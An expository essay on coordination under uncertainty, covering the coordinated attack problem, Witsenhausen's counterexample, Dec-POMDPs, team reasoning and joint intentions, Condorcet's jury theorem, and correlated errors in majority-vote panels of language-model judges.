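Alice and Bob's messages always arrived, but in 1978 the computer scientist Jim Gray described a problem in which messages might be lost. Two generals are camped on separate hills above an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but if only one attacks, he will be defeated. They can communicate only by messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will too.

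General A sends the message "Attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so B sends a confirmation. But B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, so A has to confirm the confirmation. Halpern and Moses show that no number of messages is enough. Suppose some number were enough, and take the smallest such number. Whoever sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only ever attack together, the other general must attack even if the last message is lost. That message was therefore unnecessary and a smaller number would have been enough, which is a contradiction. The generals also can't coordinate with no messages, because B would never have heard of the plan.

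Each message that arrives adds one level of knowledge: B knows the plan, then A knows that B knows it, and so on. Common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so the generals can't reach it even if every messenger gets through.

This proof depends on the generals demanding certainty. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, let them maximise their expected payoff instead. Suppose the enemy is unprepared half the time, only A can see this, and one messenger in a hundred gets lost. A successful attack is worth 1 to both generals and a failed one −10. If A attacks whenever the enemy is unprepared, and B attacks whenever A's message arrives, without either confirming anything, their expected payoff is 0.5 × (0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10) = 0.445. This is close to the 0.5 they would get with perfect messengers.

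Confirmations can even do harm if each general cares only about his own division. If A's first message gets no reply, either the message or the reply was lost. The message is slightly more likely to have been lost, so A stays in camp. B expects this and won't attack until A confirms the reply. The same reasoning applies to every later confirmation, so they never attack. If A instead sends a single message and expects no reply, he is 99 per cent sure that B received it, and attacking is an equilibrium even for selfish generals.

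Morris and Shin explain the difference with the idea of common *p*-belief. A fact is common *p*-belief if everyone assigns it a probability of at least *p*, everyone assigns a probability of at least *p* to the fact that everyone does so, and so on. The single message, if it arrives, produces common 0.99-belief that the enemy is unprepared. The endless confirmations never produce common *p*-belief for any *p* of one half or more. Suppose a game has finitely many players and actions, and each player would do strictly worse by departing from an equilibrium under common knowledge. That equilibrium then survives under common *p*-belief for some *p* below 1.

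Engineers often want a worst-case guarantee rather than a good average. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) studies a randomised version of the problem, in which an adversary decides which messages get lost but can't see the computers' random numbers. One computer secretly picks a number from 1 to *R* and includes it in its messages. Over *R* rounds, each computer counts how many levels of "everyone knows that everyone knows" it has reached, and attacks only if its count is at least as high as the secret number. The counts never differ by more than one, so the computers disagree with probability at most 1/*R*. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum proved that no method can guarantee a lower probability, so reducing the risk to 1 per cent takes 100 rounds.

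In experiments on similar problems, people usually do attack after a few messages. Lederman (2017) argues in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* that this is reasonable, and that the mistake is to assume rational people have common belief in each other's rationality. A general who has received four messages may know that some higher level of knowledge is missing and still think any sensible colleague would attack by now.

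### Actions that carry information

Members of a team can also inform each other by what they do, and this makes even very small problems hard. In 1968, the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published a counterexample with two decision-makers. Alice sees a position *x*₀, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. She can move it to *x*₁, at a cost of *k*² times the square of the distance. Bob sees *x*₁ blurred by noise with a standard deviation of 1, and guesses where it is. The team pays

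*k*²(*x*₁ − *x*₀)² + (*x*₁ − guess)²

For a single controller who remembers everything, the best rules in problems of this type are linear, meaning each action is a fixed multiple of what the controller observes or estimates. Witsenhausen showed that a team's best rules can be nonlinear. With σ = 5 and *k* = 0.2, the best linear rules give an average loss of about 0.96. If Alice instead moves every positive position to 5 and every negative one to −5, her moves contribute about 0.40 to the average loss. Bob can almost always tell the two positions apart, so his error is close to zero.

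Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, proved exactly when linear rules are best. They always are if σ is at most one half, but for larger σ, *k* must reach a threshold that rises towards 2 as σ grows. Below the threshold, the ratio of *x*₁ to *x*₀ under Alice's best rule does not converge as *x*₀ grows. No formula with finitely many polynomial pieces can describe such a rule exactly, although simple rules may perform almost as well. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, computed numerical solutions from the conditions for person-by-person optimality, which the team's best rules must satisfy but worse rules may also satisfy.

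### Many steps

Alice and Bob each acted once. The standard model for a team that acts repeatedly is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. For two robots pushing a box to a door, its components are:

- a set of agents, the two robots
- a set of states, the possible positions of the robots and the box, including a starting state
- a set of actions for each agent, such as pushing, turning and waiting
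- a transition function *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the probability of each next state given the present state and both robots' actions
- a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*), a single number for the whole team
- a set of observations for each agent, such as what its camera might show
- an observation function *O*(*o* | *a*, *s*′), the probability of each pair of observations after the robots act
- a horizon, the number of steps (an endless task has a discount factor instead, which gives later rewards less weight)

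A policy specifies what a robot does after every possible sequence of observations. The goal is to find the pair of policies with the highest expected total reward. Even small problems have a huge number of candidate pairs. If each robot has two actions and two possible observations, then over five steps it can have 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 different observation histories. That gives 2³¹ policies for each robot and 2⁶², or more than four quintillion, for the pair.

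Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, first presented in 2000, that the finite-horizon problem is NEXP-complete even for two agents. NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and NEXP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. No algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time, on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ. For a single agent with the same imperfect view, exact methods take only exponential time.

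Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. The environment picks two squares on a huge grid and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its square, and the team loses a point if the tiles break the puzzle's rules, for instance if the squares are neighbours and the tiles don't match. If the agents could see both squares, they could pick any two tiles that fit. Since each sees only one, the team can be sure of never losing a point only if the agents' policies contain a correct tiling of the whole grid.

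Some restrictions make the problem easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that it becomes NP-complete, still hard but much less so, if the agents' combined observations reveal the state and neither agent affects what happens to the other or what the other sees. Giving the team a specific goal state to reach isn't enough to make the problem easier. If there is no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can find the exact optimum in every case, but the method in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) gets within any chosen distance of it in finite time.

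Most researchers who train teams of AI agents look for approximate solutions. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes a common approach, which gives the learning algorithm extra information during training and removes it afterwards. For example, *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the full state to train a joint policy that coordinates how the agents explore. Once deployed, each agent acts only on its own history of actions and observations.

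These methods can handle problems far too large for exact solvers, but they generally can't guarantee a near-optimal result. Training may stop at policies that no agent can improve alone, like Alice and Bob's habit of never building a bicycle. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2024) keeps a guarantee of convergence by having a central planner choose the agents' decision rules one at a time, though the agents still act simultaneously. Without such a guarantee, measuring a trained team's performance may be the only way to find out how good it is.

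## Reasoning as a member of a team

Alice and Bob could fall into the habit of never building a bicycle, even though they wanted the same thing. A simpler game, called Hi-Lo, isolates the problem. Suppose they have agreed to meet for lunch but forgot to say where, and neither can phone. High is a good café and Low is a dull one:

| | Bob goes to High | Bob goes to Low |
|---|---|---|
| Alice goes to High | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
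| Alice goes to Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both going to High is an equilibrium, and so is both going to Low. (In a third, each goes to High with probability 1/3.) In practice people have no trouble with this game. Gold's *Team Reasoning*, a survey of open questions by the philosopher Natalie Gold, mentions tasks in which 54 of 56 people chose High. But best-response reasoning doesn't lead Alice there:

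1. If Bob goes to High with probability *p*, Alice expects 2*p* from High and 1 − *p* from Low. She should choose High if *p* is above 1/3.
2. Bob is rational too, so he will choose High if he thinks the probability that she will is above 1/3.
3. What he thinks she will do depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on without end.

None of these steps gives a value for *p*. If Alice and Bob each expected the other to choose Low, both would choose Low and both expectations would be correct. In standard game theory, Alice responds to what she expects Bob to do, and their shared preference for High is no evidence that he will choose it, though she may feel that it is.

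She could assume that Bob is equally likely to go to either café, which gives High an expected payoff of 1 and Low 0.5, but nothing she knows about a rational Bob supports that assumption. In *Theories of Team Agency*, Gold and Sugden (2007) find it unsatisfactory to explain success in such a transparent game by supposing the players are less than rational.

### From "I" to "we"

In team reasoning, each member asks "What should we do?" and then does their part in the answer. Gold and the economist Robert Sugden write this as an inference with four premises:

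- I am a member of this group.
- It is common knowledge in the group that every member identifies with it, meaning that they think of it as a single unit acting for a single goal.
- It is common knowledge that every member wants to maximise the group's utility, *U*.
- It is common knowledge that one combination of actions gives a higher *U* than any other.

The conclusion is "I should do my part in that combination." In the lunchtime example, *U* is the payoff that Alice and Bob share, and the best combination is for both to go to High, so Alice goes there. Her conclusion is not conditional on Bob going too, and this stops the regress. If two combinations tie for best, the inference yields no conclusion. In a group of one, it reduces to ordinary individual reasoning.

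These premises are demanding. A sceptic could object that if we may assume common knowledge of how Bob thinks, we might as well assume common knowledge that he will go to High. But the premise about identification isn't specific to either café. It applies equally well to any other game with a single best outcome for the group, and Alice still has to use the payoffs to work out that she should choose High.

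The same inference supports cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma if mutual cooperation is best for the pair. Gold and Sugden accept that "I should defect" also follows validly from individual premises. The two arguments have different premises about who is acting, and nobody can consistently accept both sets at once.

If Alice and Bob both reason this way, ascribing a goal to the pair helps predict what they do. The goal implies that they will meet at the good café, whereas their separate utilities did not determine whether they would. By Dennett's test, the pair is therefore a better candidate for agency than when each only responded to the other.

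### When people identify, and with what goal

The economist Michael Bacharach thought that people identify with a group without choosing to. Some features of a situation bring the concept "we" to mind, and a person who sees the problem as "ours" then reasons as a team member. One such feature is an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than some other outcome. Hi-Lo and the prisoner's dilemma both have such an equilibrium. But in the prisoner's dilemma a player may also notice that the other could double-cross her, which discourages her from thinking as "we". Karpus and Gold (2016), in *Team Reasoning*, compare these two ways of seeing a problem to the drawing that people can see as a goblet or two faces, but not both at once.

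Sugden thinks people choose whether to endorse team reasoning, and act on it only with some assurance that the others will too. Gold and Sugden compare this to ratifying a treaty that takes effect once enough countries have joined. A country that ratifies is committed immediately but does not have to act until then. The assurance may come from a public promise or from experience, such as seeing that people in a town generally give directions to strangers who ask.

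*Team reasoning and cooperation* (Gold, 2014) puts Bacharach's and Sugden's theories into one framework with three steps. A person notices that the group could act together, sees this as relevant to her choice, and then acts on it. Bacharach explains the move from one step to the next by psychological processes, while Sugden explains it by decisions. In neither theory is it instrumentally rational to become a team reasoner, because instrumental rationality means pursuing a given agent's goals, and the question here is who the agent is.

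Theorists of team reasoning also disagree about the group's goal. Bacharach expected a group to prefer any outcome that was better for some members and worse for none, and probably to respect some principles of fairness, but he left the question to experiments. He allowed that a group's goal might require sacrifices from its members, since he wanted to explain why people are willing to die for nationalist movements they belong to. In an early illustration he used the average of the members' payoffs as the goal, and several later researchers have done the same.

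A plan that maximizes a team's average payoff can harm some of its members. In the exchange of cameras, suppose that Alice's payoff from cheating Bob were 12 instead of 5. The average would then be (12 − 5)/2 = 3.5, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation, so the team's plan would have Bob post his camera and receive an empty box. Sugden rules this out because he sees team reasoning as cooperation for mutual advantage, so a plan must give every member more than they could guarantee alone and must require every member's participation. Bob would get −5 from this plan, but he can guarantee himself 1 by defecting.

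Sugden's condition also has a weakness in Hi-Lo. Neither player can guarantee more than 0 by any fixed choice, so meeting at the dull café also counts as mutually beneficial. In his more recent work, the team's choice between these outcomes depends on what each member has reason to believe the others will pursue. Karpus and Mantas Radzvilas proposed a measure that selects High. It puts the members' payoffs on a common scale, then scores each outcome by the gain to the member who benefits least.

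### A partner who may not think as "we"

Bacharach developed a "circumspect" version of team reasoning for cases where Alice can't be sure how Bob sees the game. Suppose each player independently team-reasons with probability ω and otherwise defects. The team's utility is the average payoff, which in the camera game is 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and (5 − 5)/2 = 0 if only one cooperates. If the pair adopts the rule "cooperate if you are a team reasoner", its expected utility is

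3ω² + 2ω(1 − ω) × 0 + (1 − ω)² = 3ω² + (1 − ω)²

The rule "always defect" is worth 1. The cooperative rule is better if 4ω² − 2ω is positive, which requires ω > 1/2. It is worth 1.24 at ω = 0.6 and 0.84 at ω = 0.4. A rule under which only one of the two should cooperate is worth 1 − ω, so it is never the best.

This calculation evaluates the rule in advance. Once Alice is thinking as "we", she can exclude the case in which only Bob does. She then expects the pair to average 3ω under the cooperative rule and 1 under the other rule, so she would favour cooperation whenever ω is above 1/3. If ω is between 1/3 and 1/2, the best rule to adopt in advance therefore differs from the one Alice would choose after learning that she is a team reasoner.

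The threshold disappears in a milder dilemma, where a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The average payoff when only one player cooperates is now 2, so the cooperative rule is worth 1 + 2ω, which is above 1 however small ω is. Alice should then cooperate even if she is almost certain that Bob will defect. Sugden objects to this conclusion. His team reasoners would defect unless they had reason to expect cooperation in return.

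Behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma supports Bacharach's model. When people play the game once, anonymously and for money, typically 40 to 50 per cent cooperate, and people who haven't studied game theory are similarly divided about what is rational. We would expect this if some players saw the game as "ours" and others as "mine". But changing ω lets the model fit many different rates of cooperation, so better tests need games in which it makes a definite prediction.

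### Experiments

Almost everyone chooses High in Hi-Lo, so the game can't show why they do. Experimenters have therefore made coordination harder and usually compared team reasoning with level-k or cognitive hierarchy theory, in which players reason as individuals. In the simplest version, level-0 players choose at random, level-1 players choose the best response to level-0 players, and level-2 players choose the best response to level-1 players.

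Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, ran experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In one game, two players each picked one of four options and got nothing unless they picked the same one. A match on any of three options paid 10 each, and a match on the fourth paid 9 each. The players could tell the options apart only by their payoffs. Against a random partner, each 10 is worth 2.5 on average and the 9 is worth 2.25, so neither level-1 nor level-2 players would choose the 9. A team reasoner would choose it, because two people aiming for a 10 have only a one in three chance of picking the same one, worth about 3.3 each on average, but they can be sure of matching on the 9.

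The Amsterdam results supported team reasoning, and the Nottingham results supported cognitive hierarchy theory. Participants had also done word tasks, which differed between the two cities. The Amsterdam tasks involved finding the odd one out, which may have drawn attention to the 9, whereas the Nottingham tasks left more room for picking favourites. If such a small difference can change how people reason, that fits Bacharach's emphasis on framing, but it also makes any single result hard to generalise.

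Marco Faillo, Alessandra Smerilli and Sugden had pairs of players choose among three slices of a pie in eleven games. Players earned money only if they chose the same slice. Karpus and Gold report the results, which include these:

| Slice 1 pays | Slice 2 pays | Slice 3 pays | Chose slice 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 10 | 10, 9 | 11, 11 | 99% |
| 9, 10 | 10, 9 | 9, 9 | 74% |
| 9, 10 | 10, 9 | 9, 8 | 4% |
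| 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 9, 9 | 18% |
| 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 11, 9 | 30% |

In every game, slices 1 and 2 were identical or mirror images of each other, so the researchers expected team reasoners to choose slice 3, the only distinctive one. Slice 3 was the most popular choice in seven of the eleven games. Cognitive hierarchy theory could explain the results in the other four games and in three of those seven.

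The second and third rows are the most informative. Level-1 players choose the slice that pays them 10, and level-2 players choose the one that pays their partner 10, so neither should choose slice 3 in either game, while team reasoners should choose it in both. Lowering one player's payoff from 9 to 8 cut the share of players choosing slice 3 from 74 to 4 per cent, which neither theory predicted.

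Karpus and Gold point out that the measure based on whoever gains least would explain this. It ranks all three slices equally in the second row, so players can use the distinctive one to coordinate, but it excludes slice 3 in the third row. The measure accounts for ten of the eleven games but fails in the last row, where it implies that nobody would choose slice 3. Since they applied it after seeing the results, it still has to be tested on new games.

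Other experiments used games in which the team's best outcome is not an equilibrium. In 2008, Andrew Colman and colleagues tested five games with three options each. In one of them, both players got 8 if they chose the team's option, but either could get 9 by switching alone, and the only equilibrium gave each player 6. Slightly more than half the participants chose the team's option in four of the games, and 86 per cent did in the fifth. Sugden suggested that a population of 50 per cent team reasoners, 40 per cent level-1 players and 10 per cent random choosers would produce similar results.

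Colman, Pulford and Lawrence (2014), in *Explaining strategic coordination*, used twelve more complicated games and got no clear result. Participants' choices were often spread across most of the available options, and in some games it wasn't clear what team reasoning predicted. In one, an outcome paying 2 and 5 had the highest average, but an outcome paying 3 each was better for whoever gained least. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, compared team reasoning with best responses to a random partner in games where players could also lose money, and their results favoured team reasoning. Reviewing most of this work in 2016, Karpus and Gold called the evidence "at best, mixed". No experiment they reviewed tested whether people choose to use team reasoning or start using it without deciding to.

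### Intending to do something together

Philosophers have studied the same subject through joint intentions. Suppose Alice and Bob are painting a fence from opposite ends, out of each other's sight. Halfway through, Bob gives up and goes home without telling her. Whether they still intend to paint the fence together depends on what a joint intention is.

Michael Bratman holds that a joint intention consists of interlocking plans. If Alice and Bob are painting a fence together, each intends that *they* paint it, through individual plans that fit together, and each is ready to adjust to the other and help if necessary. If Bob gives up without telling Alice, only she still has such an intention, so the joint intention is over although she doesn't know it. This account correctly predicts that the fence will stay half painted, but it doesn't in itself explain why Bob should have told her. For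 that, Bratman relies on ordinary moral principles, such as not letting people count on you and then disappointing them.

Margaret Gilbert thinks that Alice and Bob formed a "plural subject" by exchanging commitments. She regards the obligation to act on a commitment as part of what the word means, not as a moral claim. Bob can't cancel a joint commitment alone, so it still binds him and Alice has the standing to reproach him. However, anyone who predicted the pair's actions from that commitment would wrongly expect a finished fence.

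The AI researchers Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque wanted a definition that designers could apply to artificial agents. In their account, a team has a joint persistent goal if its members will keep pursuing it until they all mutually believe that they have achieved it, that it is impossible or that the reason for it no longer holds. A member who privately comes to believe one of these things may stop working, but must then aim to let the others know. If Bob has run out of paint and the shops are shut, he can stop painting as long as he tries to tell Alice. If he just leaves, they never strictly had a joint persistent goal, because the definition partly concerns what both will do later. Mutual belief is also as hard to reach as common knowledge when messages can get lost, so real systems have to use something weaker, such as a message and a reply.

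Gold and Sugden argue that an intention is collective if it results from team reasoning. They argue from a game like chicken in which Alice always goes straight, Bob always swerves, and both know it. Each intends to do their own part and correctly expects the other to do theirs. The two drivers aren't doing anything together, since each is only responding to what the other will do, but an early analysis by Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller seems to count this as a joint intention.

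On this view, Bob's silence can have two explanations. If he still thinks of himself as part of the pair but has decided the job is hopeless, he has made a mistake, because a plan in which he calls Alice would be better for them both. If he no longer thinks of himself as part of the pair, team reasoning gives him no reason to call.

Critics object that people often form joint intentions spontaneously, without reasoning. Gold answers that the theory describes the goal and logic behind people's actions, which need not match any conscious steps of reasoning. Elisabeth Pacherie sees an advantage in Bacharach's theory because it requires less sophisticated thinking than Bratman's and Gilbert's accounts. Young children cooperate before they can think about other people's minds in the way those accounts require.

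### Could ordinary preferences do the same work?

Ken Binmore holds that a rational player can't cooperate in a true prisoner's dilemma. If Alice sends her camera, she must care about Bob or about honesty, and the payoff table should have included that. Economists have proposed many such corrections to the payoffs, including adding a dislike of inequality or a wish to return kindness.

Gold and Sugden reply by making the correction and looking at the game that results. Suppose Alice and Bob each care only about their average payoff:

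| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Alice defects | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is Hi-Lo again, with a 3 in place of the 2. A player no longer gains by defecting against a cooperator, but mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and best-response reasoning can't choose between it and mutual cooperation. Other corrections don't help in Hi-Lo either. The players' payoffs are equal in every cell, so a dislike of inequality changes nothing. If both choose Low, each is already being as kind as the other's choice allows, so a wish to be kind gives neither a reason to switch.

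The reply works against explanations based on preferences alone, but it doesn't show that team reasoning is the only alternative. If Alice treats her own choice as evidence about Bob's, as copies of one program might, and expects him to match her with probability *p*, High is worth 2*p* and Low is worth *p*, so she chooses High while still reasoning as an individual. In the prisoner's dilemma, concern for Bob and an expectation that he will cooperate can also be enough for Alice to cooperate. Gold accepts that experiments can't easily separate these explanations from team reasoning, because identifying with a group probably makes people both kinder to its members and more confident in them.

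### Which goal, and which group?

*Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) objects that the theory of team reasoning is too general. For any Pareto-optimal outcome, some team utility function ranks it first. In the camera game, this includes the outcome where Bob sends his camera and Alice cheats him. Unless the theory restricts the team's goal, an observer can explain almost any efficient result afterwards as team reasoning.

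In virtual bargaining, proposed by Jennifer Misyak, Nick Chater and colleagues, each player considers only what the group would agree to if its members could talk. If the agreement is obvious, they can act on it without talking. Alice and Bob would quickly agree on the good café, so each can go there. Bob would not agree to let Alice cheat him, which rules out that outcome.

Imagining what the players would agree to is a sensible way to choose a goal, but an imagined agreement can't remove the incentive to cheat if a real one doesn't. Alice and Bob had actually agreed to swap cameras, and each still gained by posting an empty box. The players also need to know which agreement they would reach when several are reasonable. In the pie games, one player would have argued for the slice that paid 9 and 10, and the other for its mirror image.

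Virtual bargaining also takes the set of bargainers as given. Two bakers in a small town who ask what would be best for "us" may fix the price of bread if they mean the two of them, but they won't if they include their customers. Gold finds little or nothing in the literature on which of several groups a person will identify with.

Susan Hurley suggested that people should reason as individuals or as a group, depending on which best achieves their goals. It isn't clear whose goals those are. If they are Alice's own, she does best when Bob reasons as a team member and she doesn't. The goals could instead come from morality, as in Donald Regan's version, where everyone should join with whoever else is willing to produce the best overall consequences. Team reasoning then becomes a theory of what is right instead of a theory of rational choice. Nicholas Bardsley adds that anyone who asks "Should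 I think about what I should do, or what we should do?" is already speaking as an individual.

Gold applies team reasoning to self-control by treating a person's selves at different times as members of a team. A student might enjoy going out tonight, but her self next week may then fail an exam. If she identifies with the team of her past and future selves, she has a reason to stay in, as she planned on Monday.

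## When many voters are more accurate than one

Under team reasoning, each member should do their part in the best plan, but the members may not know which plan is best. Jurors who all want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent still have to work out whether the defendant is guilty. In 1785, the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet showed that, in favourable conditions, a majority of jurors is more likely to be right than any one juror.

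### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose three jurors each have a 0.7 probability of reaching the right verdict, independently of each other. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is right in both cases, so its probability of being right is 0.784. With five such jurors it is 0.837, and with nine it is 0.901.

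Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, states the theorem for an odd number of voters who meet these conditions:

- They choose between two options, one of which is right, and everyone votes for exactly one.
- Each voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is above one half.
- The voters are independent of each other and of any outside influence.

If voters choose independently between two options, and each is right with probability *p* greater than one half, the majority's probability of being right rises with the number of voters and approaches 1. Two extra voters can change the verdict only if the majority leads by one vote and they both vote against it. They are more likely to correct a wrong verdict than to overturn a right one, in the ratio *p* to 1 − *p*, so adding them makes the majority more accurate. Its probability of being right approaches 1 because the share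 of right votes in a large group settles close to *p*, which is above one half.

### Weak and unequal voters

By the same arithmetic, a majority is less accurate than a single juror when each juror is right less than half the time. If each juror is right with probability 0.4, a majority of three is right with probability 0.352, and a very large jury is almost always wrong. Even experts can be right less than half the time when one option is very specific. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), a climate panel votes on whether temperatures will rise by 2.3 degrees. If they will, most members may still vote no, because the evidence fits many nearby figures equally well.

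Voters also differ in ability. If one juror is right with probability 0.9 and the other two with probability 0.6 each, their majority is right with probability 0.792. This is below the best-member benchmark, the accuracy of the strongest juror alone. With jurors at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, the majority is right with probability 0.826, which is above the benchmark.

If the voters are independent and their abilities are known, the most accurate rule gives each vote a weight of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). In the first jury, the expert's vote gets a weight of 2.2 and the others get 0.4 each, so the jury should always follow the expert. In the second, the weights are 1.4, 0.8 and 0.8, so the two weaker jurors can outvote the strongest.

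### Shared causes of error

A secret ballot stops jurors from copying each other, but it doesn't make their errors independent. They have all heard the same witnesses, and a convincing liar may mislead all of them.

Suppose each juror is right with probability 0.8 when the evidence is sound, which it is in five cases out of six, and with probability 0.2 when it is misleading. Each juror's overall probability of being right is still 0.7, but a majority of three is right with probability 0.764 instead of 0.784, and a majority of nine with probability 0.820 instead of 0.901. No jury can do better than 5/6, or about 0.833, because a very large one gets nearly every misleading case wrong.

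The jurors err independently if we look at the sound and misleading cases separately, but in the misleading cases they are not competent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between the theorem's premises. It describes a later theorem by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann that allows for misleading cases, as long as voters' competence exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. Larger groups are still more accurate under this theorem, but their accuracy levels off below 1, as it does here.

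### The effective number of votes

Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information correlated answers provide. Count each vote as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose each vote has variance σ² and every pair of votes has correlation ρ. The share of right votes among *n* voters then has variance

σ²/*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With *m* independent voters, the variance would be σ²/*m*. The two are equal when

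*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

This *m* is the effective number of votes. Nine voters with a correlation of 0.44 count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44), or about 2.0. Infinitely many would count as only 1/0.44, or about 2.3.

The effective number doesn't determine how accurate the majority is. In the example with misleading evidence, the correlation is 0.24. Karge analyses correlation caused by an opinion leader who is as competent as the voters. Each voter copies the leader with probability π and otherwise decides alone, which gives a correlation of π², or 0.25 if π is 0.5. With that π, when the leader is wrong, each voter is right with probability only 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so a very large group is right only when the leader is. Its accuracy is 0.7, the same as a single voter's, whereas the large jury with occasional misleading evidence reached 0.833.

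### Voting against one's own belief

The theorem also assumes that people vote for the option they think is right. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, found that voting this way may not be rational, even if everyone wants the group to get the right answer.

For example, suppose nine jurors each examine different evidence, and guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start. Each juror finds something incriminating with probability 0.9 if the defendant is guilty and 0.4 if not. A juror who finds something incriminating should think guilt 69 per cent likely. However, her vote matters only if the other eight are split four to four. If they voted sincerely, four of them found nothing incriminating, which would be very unusual if the defendant were guilty. Given that split and her own evidence, guilt is only about 4 per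 cent likely, so she should vote to acquit.

If every juror reasoned like this, they would acquit everyone. That isn't an equilibrium either, because the reasoning assumes that the others vote sincerely. Changing the voting rule to require seven votes for conviction solves the problem. A juror's vote then matters only when six others vote to convict. In that case, guilt is 89 per cent likely if she found something incriminating and 38 per cent likely if she didn't, so she should vote sincerely.

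Even under simple majority rule, the jurors share a goal, so any combination of strategies that best serves it is an equilibrium. If sincere voting would make a large jury reliable, then some equilibrium is at least as reliable. Many real voters probably don't calculate this way, or care more about voting honestly than about the tiny chance of deciding the outcome.

### Panels of language models

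Developers often ask several language models to judge an answer and then take the majority view. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In two of the tests, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In a third, they picked the better of two explanations. These three tests had 1,000 items each, and the answer that 100 people gave most often counted as correct. A fourth test, RewardBench, asked which of two replies to a user was better.

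| Test | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.18 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.35 |
| Explanations (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.48 |
| Replies (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 1.99 |

On MNLI, Kohli also simulated judges who made the same kinds of errors at the same rates but voted independently. Their majority would have been right about 94 per cent of the time, 22 percentage points more often than the real panel. When all nine real judges agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

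Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since the answer counted as correct is simply the one most people chose. But the judges' errors were still strongly correlated on items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, and the panel provided only 2.67 effective votes on those items. The panel did better than its average member, which scored 67.5 per cent on MNLI, so a user who doesn't know which judge is best may still gain from a vote.

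Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The majority vote scored 0.843, which beat 11 of the models but fell short of the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.905. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's weak performance to these shared mistakes. Unequal ability probably contributed too, because every vote counted equally even though the models' scores ranged from 0.577 to 0.905.

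At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. Manrique and colleagues take this to mean that the group "knows" the answers but can't extract them by voting. The figure is weak evidence for that, because if 15 people each guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7 per cent of the time.

### What helps a panel

Adding more judges helps very little. In Kohli's main test, five judges provided 1.96 effective votes on average, and the other four added only 0.22. Choosing models from different companies did not help much either. Errors were only slightly more correlated within model families than between them, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2 per cent. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy raised the panel's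 accuracy to just 72.2 per cent.

In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to approve factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. Each model judged every item four times. The typical correlation between a model's repeated judgments was close to 1, and a majority vote over three of them barely reduced its losses. Between open models from different families, the typical correlation was about 0.6.

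These figures are for the continuous scores that Li and Hai assume lie behind the votes. For models that approve half of all items, a score correlation of 0.6 means a correlation of about 0.41 between their votes, similar to Kohli's figures. In Li and Hai's simplest model, if the score correlation is 0.6 and each agent is right 80 per cent of the time, a majority vote of infinitely many agents would still be wrong about 14 per cent of the time.

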